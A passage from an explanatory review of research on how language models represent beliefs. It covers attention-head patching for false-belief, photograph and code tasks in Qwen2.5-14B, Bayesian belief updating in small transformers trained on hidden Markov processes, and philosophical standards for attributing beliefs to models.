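To find out which heads matter, Sahin and colleagues ran the model on a source text, copied one head's output at the last token into a run on a target text, and measured how much the answer shifted. The two texts differed in divergence, in the right answer, or in both. For example, if the truck in the target story goes from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses the move, the right answer is "Elm Avenue".

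| What differs | Source story | Right answer in the source | Expected answer after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, and Alice watches | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane |
| Answer only | Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, and Alice misses it | Juniper Lane | Juniper Lane |
| Both | Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and Alice watches | Juniper Lane | Juniper Lane |

When the two stories differ only in divergence, "Juniper Lane" is the wrong answer to both, like "beer" in the experiment by Prakash and colleagues. A head that carried only the words "Elm Avenue" couldn't produce "Juniper Lane". A head that signals whether Alice's belief is up to date could, because in the target story an up-to-date belief would put the truck on Juniper Lane.

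The researchers scored each head with a measure they took from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. It uses logits, the numbers a model gives to possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. If L is a logit before the copying and L′ the same logit afterwards, the score is

(L′ of the expected answer − L′ of the right answer) − (L of the expected answer − L of the right answer).

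Suppose the model gives "Elm Avenue" a logit of 12 and "Juniper Lane" 7, and copying a head's output changes them to 10 and 9. The score is (9 − 10) − (7 − 12) = 4. The model still answers "Elm Avenue", so a head can have a high score without changing the answer.

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers of 40 heads. Sahin and colleagues scored all 1,920 heads, usually using about 150 pairs of texts for each plot and direction of copying. They then compared the resulting profiles, each a list of every head's average score.

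### Divergence heads and retrieval heads

The heads that mattered most when only divergence changed, which the researchers call divergence heads, were mainly in layers 29 to 35. What they call retrieval heads, which mattered most when only the answer changed, were mainly in layers 36 to 46. In the belief task, the two groups shared only five heads, and the correlation between their profiles was 0.26.

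When both divergence and the answer changed, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores in the two separate experiments. The correlation between the sums and the actual scores was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. To test whether this was only because heads in the same layer have similar effects, the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer. The correlation then never exceeded 0.45. The scores added up equally well in Google's Gemma-2-27B.

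The addition isn't exact. In Qwen's belief stories, the best fit weights the answer scores by 0.79 instead of 1, so the retrieval heads had somewhat less effect when divergence changed too. But the result supports a two-step account, in which one group of heads signals whether to use the old or the current value and another retrieves it.

Retrieval heads have little to do with beliefs in particular. When Sahin and colleagues removed Alice's belief from the stories and asked only where the truck was, the answer profile correlated at 0.92 with the one for beliefs. Yang and colleagues had already found heads with a similar function in Llama-3-70B, using a task with no story. The model had to continue patterns of random tokens, such as ABA, and heads in its later layers attended to the token that would come next. If any part of the process is specific to beliefs, it is more likely to be the divergence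 heads.

### How similar the tasks are

| Tasks compared | Correlation of divergence profiles | Correlation of answer profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |

These figures treat negative scores as zero, but including them makes little difference. The high correlation between beliefs and code is striking because the Python texts have no characters, events or places, so a mechanism tied to familiar false-belief stories would be unlikely to produce it. The code task is a later addition to the project. Sahin (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, had already found overlapping heads for beliefs and photographs. In Gemma, the researchers ran the patching experiments only on stories, where the heads for beliefs and photographs also overlapped.

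Individual heads can still differ between tasks when the correlation across 1,920 heads is high, because a few heads with large scores can dominate it. In Qwen, 49 heads had a statistically significant divergence effect for beliefs and 19 for photographs, so at least 30 of the belief heads missed the threshold for photographs. That threshold was higher, so some of these heads may still affect answers about photographs, but a few could be specific to beliefs. The study doesn't test these heads separately.

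Sahin and colleagues tested whether the shared heads also carry a shared signal. They selected 22 divergence heads using the belief stories and calculated how each head's average output differed between diverged and up-to-date texts. This gave them three directions per head, one each for beliefs, photographs and code. They shifted the heads' outputs along these directions to move the model towards the wrong answer.

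On belief stories, the photograph directions moved the answer by 23.2 logits, the belief directions by 20.9 and the code directions by 15.6, each compared with a random push of the same size. A one-logit shift multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7, so even the code directions multiplied the odds by several million. Reversing the push strengthened the right answer. Swapping the directions among the 22 heads removed nearly all of the effect, so each head needs its own direction.

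| Texts the researchers steered | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Each percentage is an effect relative to that of the task's own directions. The researchers calculated those directions from the same texts they tested them on, which should give the task's own directions an advantage. Yet on belief stories the photograph directions worked at least as well as the belief directions, so this test gives no evidence that these heads depend on anything specific to beliefs.

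Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. Code directions had less than a quarter of the expected effect on photographs, and both kinds of story directions had less than two fifths of the expected effect on code. The heads therefore carry a signal that the tasks partly share, along with information that differs between them.

### Where the retrieval heads attend

The experiments with head outputs can't show whether attention weights matter, so Sahin and colleagues measured the attention of 26 retrieval heads in layers 42 to 46, from the last token to the names of the two places. They averaged over 225 stories of each kind.

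| | Weight on the old location | Weight on the current location |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has a false belief | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| Alice has a true belief | 6.8% | 12.0% |

The weights vary with Alice's belief, so they pass the covariation test on these stories. They look small because the heads also attend to the rest of the prompt, including the instruction about how to answer. In a separate measurement on a different selection of heads, the correct location received about a third of all attention in the belief stories. Across the three tasks, it received 10 to 27 times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly over the tokens.

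The researchers then calculated the average difference in the residual stream between false-belief and true-belief stories, at the last token after layer 41. Subtracting four times this difference vector from the residual stream in false-belief stories made the retrieval heads attend more to the current location than to the old one. Adding it in true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

The model's answers changed much less. On false-belief stories, the share of right answers fell from 96.9% to 94.2%, about the same as after a random change of the same size (94.7%). On true-belief stories, it fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% after a random change. In nearly all the new errors, the model gave the old location, as predicted. Most answers stayed right, even though the heads now attended more to the wrong place on average.

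The intervention may have changed so few answers because it came too late. Retrieval heads begin at around layer 36, so by layer 41 some of them have probably already added the right answer to the residual stream. The intervention also did some general damage. Adding the direction to false-belief stories should have supported the right answer, but accuracy fell from 96.9% to 83.1%. On simple questions about where something is that didn't involve beliefs, the average probability of the right answer fell from 0.90 to 0.63.

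### Changing only the queries

A further experiment separates the effect of the attention weights from the other effects of changing the residual stream. A head's query affects its output only through the attention weights, so if copying the queries from a steered run into a normal run changes the answer, the weights must be responsible.

Sahin and colleagues did this for the 26 retrieval heads. They also did the reverse, leaving the steering on but restoring the heads' normal queries. The table shows the effects in logits.

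| | False-belief stories | True-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the wrong answer from steering | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| Shift when only the retrieval heads' queries change | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Part of the shift undone by restoring those queries | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Part undone by restoring other heads' queries | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Changing the queries alone reproduced about 30% of the shift in false-belief stories and 33% in true-belief stories. Restoring the original queries undid 21% and 58% of the shift, respectively. So the attention weights of these heads help determine the answer, though much of the effect occurs through other paths. For example, later feed-forward networks also take the altered residual stream as input.

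This is stronger evidence for a causal role than a heat map, and it partly answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-picked weights. But the model computed these weights from a vector that the researchers had shifted by four times the usual difference between the two kinds of story. Copying the queries from an ordinary story in which Alice watches the move would test whether the weights play the same role under normal conditions. The researchers also replaced whole queries, which changes attention to every token, so the effect may depend partly on attention to words other than the two locations.

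The attention weights partly meet the test for causal use but fail the test for specificity, because the signal that helps direct them also responds in cases involving photographs and Python lists, and the retrieval heads also help answer questions that involve no belief.

### Divergence or the first place mentioned

In all these stories, the old location comes first in the text and the current one second. A head that seems to signal an outdated belief could therefore just be signalling "use the first place mentioned". The photograph stories have the same order, so they can't rule this out.

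Code makes it possible to separate the two. Sahin and colleagues wrote 144 short programs that varied which entry the question was about and added unrelated lists before or after it. They compared the divergence heads' outputs for every pair of programs. If the heads signal divergence, their outputs should be more alike for two programs with copies than for one with a copy and one with a second name. For heads selected on code, the correlation with this pattern was 0.85, compared with at most 0.21 for patterns based on position.

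Similar outputs don't prove that the heads affect the answer for this reason, so the researchers also wrote pairs of programs with the same right answer, in the same position, in texts of the same length. Patching the divergence heads still moved the model's preference about 90% to 100% as much as when the positions differed. These heads can therefore affect answers about code without relying on the answer's position, but no equivalent test exists for the stories.

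Despite their name, "divergence heads" may signal that a record is separate from its source, and not that a particular fact is out of date. In some programs, the question was about an entry that was the same in the copy and the original, because the program had changed a different entry. The heads' outputs still reflected whether the list was a copy, but didn't measurably reflect whether that entry had changed. Position also mattered more in this experiment, and correlated more strongly with the heads' outputs than divergence did.

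For beliefs, this leaves open whether the heads respond once Alice has driven away and can no longer see the truck, or only once Bob has moved it. A story in which she leaves and the truck stays put would distinguish the two possibilities, but the truck moves in every story in the study.

### False beliefs and photographs in the human brain

Neuroscientists have used the same comparison to look for a brain region specific to thinking about minds. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, scanned people while they read short stories. In one, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film develops. A region in the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. In seven people whose region the researchers had located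 using other stories, its signal rose by 1.6% for beliefs and 0.7% for photographs.

The region also responded to stories about what people want, but it responded no more to descriptions of a person's appearance than to descriptions of objects. Saxe and Kanwisher concluded that it deals specifically with the contents of other people's minds. Researchers still use the comparison to locate such regions, as in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, a 2026 brain-mapping study.

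If they are right, people have something that Sahin and colleagues didn't find in Qwen. But other researchers dispute this. Jason Mitchell pointed out that a similar region is active in tasks that require shifting attention and have nothing to do with other people. *False belief vs. false photographs* (Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta, 2011) found that people read the photograph stories more slowly than the belief stories and made more mistakes when asked what the photograph showed. People with better working memory made fewer of those mistakes. Activity in the region is known to fall as the load on working memory rises, so the region might respond less to the photograph stories because they are harder.

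Brain scans also show only correlation, whereas patching tests causal use, so brain damage is a closer, though cruder, human counterpart to patching. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, gave 11 patients matched video tasks about false beliefs and misleading photographs. Four passed both tasks and seven failed both. Three of the seven had damage around the left temporoparietal junction but did well on control tests of memory and of resisting an obvious wrong answer.

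This resembles the result in Qwen, where the same heads affect answers about beliefs and photographs. It doesn't settle whether people use the same mechanism for both, since an injury can affect neighbouring regions with different functions. Apperly and colleagues also note evidence for separate mechanisms. Several studies found that autistic children do better on photograph tasks than on false-belief tasks, though critics argue that the photograph tasks were easier in other ways.

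### Is an old photograph false?

Apperly and colleagues also discuss an objection by the psychologist Josef Perner, who argued in 1995 that an outdated photograph isn't false. It correctly shows how things were when someone took it, whereas a false belief misrepresents the present. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* illustrates the difference with a story about Julia, who thinks an ice cream van has gone to the lake when it has turned off to the town hall. Julia and the reader disagree about where the van is now, but the reader can accept a photograph of where it used to be as accurate.

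The objection applies to the photographs in the truck stories and even more clearly to the Python lists, since a copied list is not a claim about the original. If Qwen uses the same heads for all three tasks, it may answer questions about Alice's false belief by retrieving an earlier state of the world, without representing her as wrong about the present one. This is a more natural conclusion than that the tasks are too different to compare fairly.

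Apperly and colleagues avoided Perner's objection by using the photograph as a clue to an object's current location, so that it became misleading when someone swapped the boxes. A similar text for language models could include a sign giving the food truck's location as Elm Avenue after the truck has moved. The information on the sign would be false about the present, even though a sign has no mind.

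### Looking for theory-of-mind units in other models

Two other studies applied the brain researchers' method to language models. They compared the models' activity during stories about beliefs with their activity during control stories and picked out the units that differed most. They then set those units to zero and tested the models again. A unit is a single number in the vector that a layer produces, so the studies don't isolate attention heads.

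Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used ten false-belief stories and ten photograph stories to choose 1% of the units in each of 11 language models. Removing these units lowered scores on three theory-of-mind tests no more than removing randomly chosen units did. Removing units chosen with arithmetic problems lowered the scores more.

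Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used many more stories, with 100 new texts for each type, and tested 20 models. This time, removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores more than removing the units that differed least. But in the models they checked, it similarly impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are as a text describes changes. Much of what theory-of-mind tests measure may be the ability to keep track of the world. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) also supports this, finding that most of the remaining errors on such tests disappear when a model receives a reliable record of the state of the world.

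These studies fit the evidence for shared mechanisms, but they can't confirm that the divergence heads are part of them. Units that are more active during a task don't necessarily affect the answer, which may be why Jamaa and colleagues found no selective damage.

### Which belief-specific steps could remain

Sahin and colleagues say that their results don't rule out processes specific to beliefs. Such processes might operate earlier in the text. The researchers patched heads only at the last token, by which point the model may already have inferred that Alice missed the move. This requires inferring what she knows from what she could see, whereas a photograph story requires inferring what the picture shows from when it was taken. The model could make these inferences separately and then pass the results to the same divergence heads. Patching heads at the sentence about Alice driving away,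 and at the matching sentence about the photographer, would test this.

The stories are also very simple. Each of the three plots has two possible answers and a single change, so a model could handle them with a fairly abstract template. The study doesn't include nested beliefs or characters who later receive new and possibly false information.

The stories also don't require the model to keep two people's beliefs apart, as it would have to if Alice missed the move and Carol watched it. In the programs that contained both a copy and a second name, the divergence heads distinguished which list the question was about. It is unknown whether they would also distinguish Alice's belief from Carol's. If they do, their signal would have to combine with something that identifies the person, such as the ordering IDs in a lookback.

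## Small transformers whose attention performs Bayesian updating

For some very simple kinds of text, researchers can calculate what a transformer's attention weights should be before looking at them. They train small transformers on sequences from a random process whose hidden workings they know, then compare the models' vectors and weights with those an ideal observer of the process would need. The "beliefs" in this work are probabilities about the source of the text, not the beliefs of a character in it.

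### A marble that moves unseen

A hidden Markov process has a state that nobody can observe directly. At each step, the state may change, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the process produces a visible symbol that gives a clue to the state. An ideal observer, who knows how the process works but sees only the symbols, keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

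Suppose a marble is in a basket or a box. At each step, someone moves it to the other container with probability 0.1, and then a witness names a container and is right 80% of the time. An observer starts with a belief state of (0.5, 0.5) for the basket and the box, and the first report is "basket". Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of hearing that report if the marble is in that container, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the basket and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the box. Dividing by the total of 0.50 gives a new belief state of (0.80, 0.20).

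Before the second report, the marble may have moved, so the probability of the basket drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the witness says "basket" again, the two products are 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052, and the new belief state is (0.92, 0.08). The first "basket" raised the probability by 0.30 and the second by 0.18. The effect of a report depends on what the observer already believes, so the exact calculation has to take the reports one at a time.

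### Belief states in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on data from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state is most likely to emit its own symbol. A belief state consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1. It can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. When the researchers used linear regression to map the model's final residual-stream vectors onto the triangle, the same fractal appeared.

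The vectors had 64 entries, and a regression with that many inputs can fit patterns that aren't there. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the map on 20% of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

They also used a process called RRXOR, which produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The observer has to work out where in this cycle the sequence is. There are 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The model therefore keeps information that matters only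 for later bits, although it was trained to predict the next one. The belief states could be read only from the vectors of all layers combined.

These results pass the covariation test, but they don't show how the model computes the belief states. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether it performs Bayesian updating. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so good predictions don't require a linear representation of them.

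### Adding instead of updating

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) analyzed what attention contributes in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. In a one-layer transformer, a head adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once, and each token's value vector depends only on that token and its position. The contribution of "basket" therefore can't depend on what the observer believed when the report came in, so the head can't carry out the exact Bayesian update.

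What it can do is start from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, π, and add a separate correction for each token. The approximate belief at position d is then

π + Σ [P(state at d | token at s) − π], summed over positions s from 1 to d.

Each bracket is the change that one token would make if the observer had seen nothing else. In the marble example, a new report of "basket" adds 0.30. A report from one step earlier adds 0.24, because the marble may have moved since. Each further step multiplies the change by 0.8 (1 − 2 × 0.1).

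| Reports, in order | Exact probability of the basket | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| "basket", "basket" | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| "box", "basket" | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| "basket", "box" | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| "box", "box" | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The sum is a good approximation when the reports conflict, but when they agree it overshoots the range of possible probabilities, because it treats each report as if it were the only one. Piotrowski and colleagues call this constrained belief updating. In their account, attention computes the sum, and the feed-forward network then converts it into the exact belief state.

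*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) describes a redesigned attention layer that performs Bayesian filtering (step-by-step updating) in parallel. The weighted sum in standard attention therefore seems to be the obstacle to this kind of updating, rather than parallel computation itself.

### Predicted and learned attention weights

In Mess3, the hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. The theory predicts that attention weights shrink by the same factor. If x is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so a token should get 55% as much weight at two steps back as at one, and 30% as much at three. The weight should not depend on which symbol the token is. That information should be in the value vectors, which should point in three directions, one for each symbol.

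Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3. The attention weights followed the predicted decay and hardly depended on the symbols. The value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle. After attention, the residual stream matched the sum of corrections, and after the feed-forward network, it matched the exact belief states.

The formula closely describes the vectors after attention only when a state produces its own symbol with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.6. The starting vectors of the first two tokens pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and the researchers don't understand why. They also have no equation for what the feed-forward network does.

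The theory also predicts when a model should fail. If x is above one third, the process tends to leave its current state, and the factor 1 − 3x is negative. A symbol from one step back is then evidence against the state most likely to produce it, and a symbol from two steps back is evidence for that state. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head shouldn't be able to represent this pattern. Models with one head got the belief states wrong, while models with two heads got them right. The two heads covered alternate positions, and their value vectors pointed in opposite directions.

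Attention weights have a clearer mathematical role in belief updating here than in any other case. They determine how much old evidence still counts. They also matter causally, since earlier tokens can affect the prediction only through attention. But the weights fail the covariation test because they stay almost the same whatever symbols the model has seen, and therefore across belief states. A heat map of them would show how quickly evidence loses influence, but not which hidden state the model assigns a high probability. That information is in the residual stream, which combines the weights with the values.

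### When no single symbol is informative

The formula fails for RRXOR because the useful information is in combinations of bits, which a sum of separate corrections leaves out. Suppose the observer sees only a single 0. If it was the first random bit of a cycle, the third bit will depend on the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One step later, the 0 therefore gives the observer no information about the hidden state. The same is true of every earlier bit, so all the corrections except the one for the current token are zero.

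In a short follow-up project in 2025, researchers trained a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer on RRXOR. The lowest possible loss was 89% of the model's loss, so the model did fairly well, and its attention must have done something the formula doesn't describe. Some signs of constrained updating remained. Attention weights decayed with distance, though in the last layer instead of the first, and the researchers couldn't connect the rate of decay to any property of the process. Value vectors clustered by symbol, but much less neatly than in Mess3. A model with several layers can combine bits in one layer and use the result in the next, so explaining it may require a theory that covers more than one layer of attention.

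### Probabilities about tokens

The weights in Mess3 discount old evidence, whereas other accounts treat attention weights as probabilities. Suppose a query is a noisy copy of one token's key, and we want to infer which token it came from. If the noise is Gaussian with variance √d, all keys have the same length and every token is equally likely beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives exactly the softmax weights. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) examines assumptions of this kind, under which a head's output is the expectation of the value vector given the query.

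On this reading, the weight of 0.79 in the first worked example is the probability that the query came from the token "Sally", not a probability about where the marble is or what Sally thinks. Chedid leaves open when trained models meet the assumptions. A related theory in *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) maps layers of self-attention onto belief propagation, an algorithm in which linked variables exchange messages about their likely values.

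In experiments, attention plays a smaller role. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, gave their models a new hidden Markov process in every text, with a description of it at the start, so that memorising one process wouldn't help. They compared the uncertainty of the model's predictions with the uncertainty of exact Bayesian predictions. The average difference was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the length used in training and 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. A version without attention in the top two layers did almost as well at the training length, but its error on the longer sequences was 1.79 bits.

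Agarwal and colleagues' probes suggest that the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating, while attention retrieves the information used in those updates. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes the same division. However, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports that attention weights in small models closely match exact Bayesian probabilities, so the division may depend on the task.

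The tiny error depends heavily on the setup. When Agarwal and colleagues compared different designs, a transformer of nearly the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. Mamba, which has no attention, did better in that comparison, with an error of 0.024 bits, so attention is not the only way to perform Bayesian updating.

Longer training doesn't necessarily lead to the exact answer either. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, and their representations of the belief states kept improving. But in one model trained for 100 million steps, the error later rose again and began to level off.

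A simpler possible explanation is that attention in these models implements a rule that uses only a short window of recent symbols and doesn't need to carry a belief state forward. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained on a single hidden Markov process, that attended to a few recent tokens and predicted about as well as such a rule. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when evidence fades quickly. If a symbol's weight is multiplied by 0.55 at each step, a symbol from eight steps back counts for less than 1% as much as the latest one. At 0.85, it still counts for 27%, so processes that change slowly would provide a better test.

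### From three hidden states to language

The processes Shai and colleagues used had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A full belief state for ordinary language would need more numbers than the residual stream can hold, so a model would have to compress it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) shows one way this can happen. Transformers were trained on five independent hidden processes at once. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, but the models used about 10, with a separate set for each process.

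*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real language by steering a model's writing so that a hidden variable with eight values subtly influenced it. A smaller model trained on this text tracked the variable well enough that a linear readout of its vectors picked the right value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. But a control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped at random instead of moving between neighbouring values, still got 52% on the first model's text. Most of the success therefore came from detecting traces of the current value, and only a little from having learned how the variable changes.

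Evidence from large models is thinner. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the triangle of belief states. For five of the 13 candidates, the mixture of features predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of these five also gave promising results when used to steer the model, and it seemed to concern grammatical person. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found structured representations of probabilities in language models, but only for sequences of numbers. These studies examined the models' vectors, so they don't show what role attention weights play.

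Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, intervened on attention in a large model, a version of Gemma-2 9B trained to recommend flights as an ideal Bayesian assistant would after seeing which flights a user had chosen in earlier rounds. The model agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers blocked attention so that information could only pass from one round to the next, as in step-by-step updating, agreement fell to 56%. When the model could only gather evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%.

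The model therefore seems to depend more on gathering evidence in parallel, as in constrained belief updating, though that alone is not enough. It had not been trained with blocked attention, which may explain part of both drops. It had also been trained to imitate Bayesian answers, so the result is weak evidence about models that learn only from ordinary text.

### Whose belief?

In the small models, the belief is about the state of the process that produces the symbols. If the text were a story about Sally, that state would include the plot and perhaps what Sally thinks, since both affect the next word. A model could assign a probability close to 1 both to Sally thinking the marble is in the basket and to the marble actually being in the box.

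One view is that "belief" applies even in its ordinary sense. The model's probabilities respond to evidence much as a reasonable person's degrees of belief should, and they can guide choices. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted vectors representing a different belief about the user's preferences, the model's recommendations usually changed or stayed the same in line with Bayes' rule. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

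The opposing view is that this is only a technical use of the word. A satellite navigation device also updates probabilities about where it is, and few people would say that it has opinions about its location. In the Mess3 models, the three hidden states represent nothing outside the process, and the probabilities are useful only for predicting the next symbol. Tsvilodub and colleagues studied a model that does more with its probabilities, but they still conclude that it is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker", because it only partly uses the beliefs it encodes.

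## The philosophical dispute over belief-like states in attention

Philosophers disagree about what a transformer would need, besides probabilities that respond to evidence, to have beliefs. Some judge a system only by what it does, while others also consider what happens inside it, which makes attention more relevant to the argument.

### Predictable behaviour or an inner role

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to ChatGPT in 2025. Beckmann and Butlin describe them as arguing that one can often predict a chatbot's behaviour by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue any goals set in the prompt. Representationalists also care about prediction, but they look for an internal state that has the right content and functions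 as a belief. Suppose a user mentions a peanut allergy, and the model later leaves peanuts out of a recipe. An interpretationist can say that the model believed the user was allergic. A representationalist would also want to find a representation of the allergy that influenced the recipe.

For an interpretationist who considers only behaviour, attention evidence can't settle whether a model has beliefs. On this view, two models that behave alike in every situation have the same beliefs, even if one of them has no attention heads. The evidence can still improve predictions of what a model will do. Someone who thinks the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model understands what David believes will often mispredict its answers when David watches the wine being moved, and knowing how strongly the model responds to "thinks" would make those predictions more accurate.

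Chalmers traces the interpretive approach to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who in the 1970s asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs from scratch. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, while Lewis's could use every physical fact about the person. Under Lewis's rules, attention weights would be legitimate evidence about a model.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that large language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation. However, *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Levinstein consider it inconclusive whether these representations amount to beliefs or desires.

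### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for beliefs inside the model, mainly for practical reasons, though they accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. Researchers can read every number in an open model. One way to get people to reveal how confident they are is to pay them for accurate forecasts, but this doesn't work on a model. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs, a reason that has weakened as models have begun to carry out long tasks on their own.

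They look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and that helps determine the model's output. The tag is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards, which they call accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These standards concern the model's own beliefs, so applying them to Sally's means replacing "true" with "true according to Sally".

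To meet the accuracy condition, the tag should be mostly right about things the model has had a good chance to learn, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Otherwise, true beliefs couldn't help explain the model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting an unfamiliar language, where one starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving to harder ones, such as monetary policy. Accuracy isn't enough, because a tag for "true and easy to verify online" could give the same readings as a tag for "true" on every test sentence.

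An attention weight can be right or wrong only under a rule for decoding it. A weight of 0.6 on "basket", for example, could be decoded with the rule "Sally thinks the marble is in whichever place has the higher weight". The same rule applied to Alice is right on average for the retrieval heads that Sahin and colleagues measured, since they favoured the old location when Alice missed the move and the current one when she saw it. The averages don't show how often the rule would be right in individual stories, but they show that attention weights could in principle meet this standard.

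**Coherence** means that the tags should fit together. If a model is confident that Paris is in France, it should have little confidence that Paris is not in France. Reversing the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" shouldn't change the tag.

Attention weights resemble degrees of belief in that they add up to 1, like the probabilities of competing possibilities, but they are divided among tokens, and a text can mention the same place twice. If "basket" has an attention score of 2, "box" has a score of 0, and all other tokens are ignored, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the question then mentions the box again and the new token also scores 0, the weight on "basket" falls to 0.79. Asking about the box is no evidence that the marble is in it, so a coherent degree of belief wouldn't change.

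Comparing scores instead of weights would solve this problem, but Herrmann and Levinstein also require the tag to work for combinations of sentences. It is unclear which token's weight would give the model's confidence that the marble is in the basket *and* Anne has left the room.

**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Otherwise, researchers couldn't use it to discover what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity in the residual stream. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities can differ between positive and negated statements.

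A rule that compares the attention weights on two places applies to far fewer cases, because the text must name both. To judge whether Paris is the capital of France, a model has to use what it learned in training, and the sentence names no other city to compare. At best, such a rule could show how the model interprets a text.

The model should **use** the tag as people use beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine altering the vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model represents the sentence as false, then asking it what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using the representation to give advice.

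Attention weights do best by this standard. Sahin and colleagues shifted a model's preferred answer by changing only the queries of its retrieval heads, which changed their attention weights. But they tested the same kind of question they had used to identify those heads. A test closer to the umbrella example would be to ask the model to write Alice a message that could save her a wasted trip. If redirecting the heads' attention made the model stop warning her that the truck had moved, the weights would guide its advice as well as its answers to direct questions.

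The problems with accuracy, coherence and uniformity mostly apply to the idea that an attention weight is itself the tag. A tag could still exist in the residual stream or the value vectors, with attention moving it to where it is used.

### What passes from one token to the next

Beckmann and Butlin, who defend a view of this kind, ask what a chatbot's mental states would belong to, if it has any. The candidates include the model, the hardware that runs it, a single conversation and a persona (a stable character the model adopts). Of the candidates in earlier work, they favour the model as it runs in a single conversation, because of what attention carries through that conversation.

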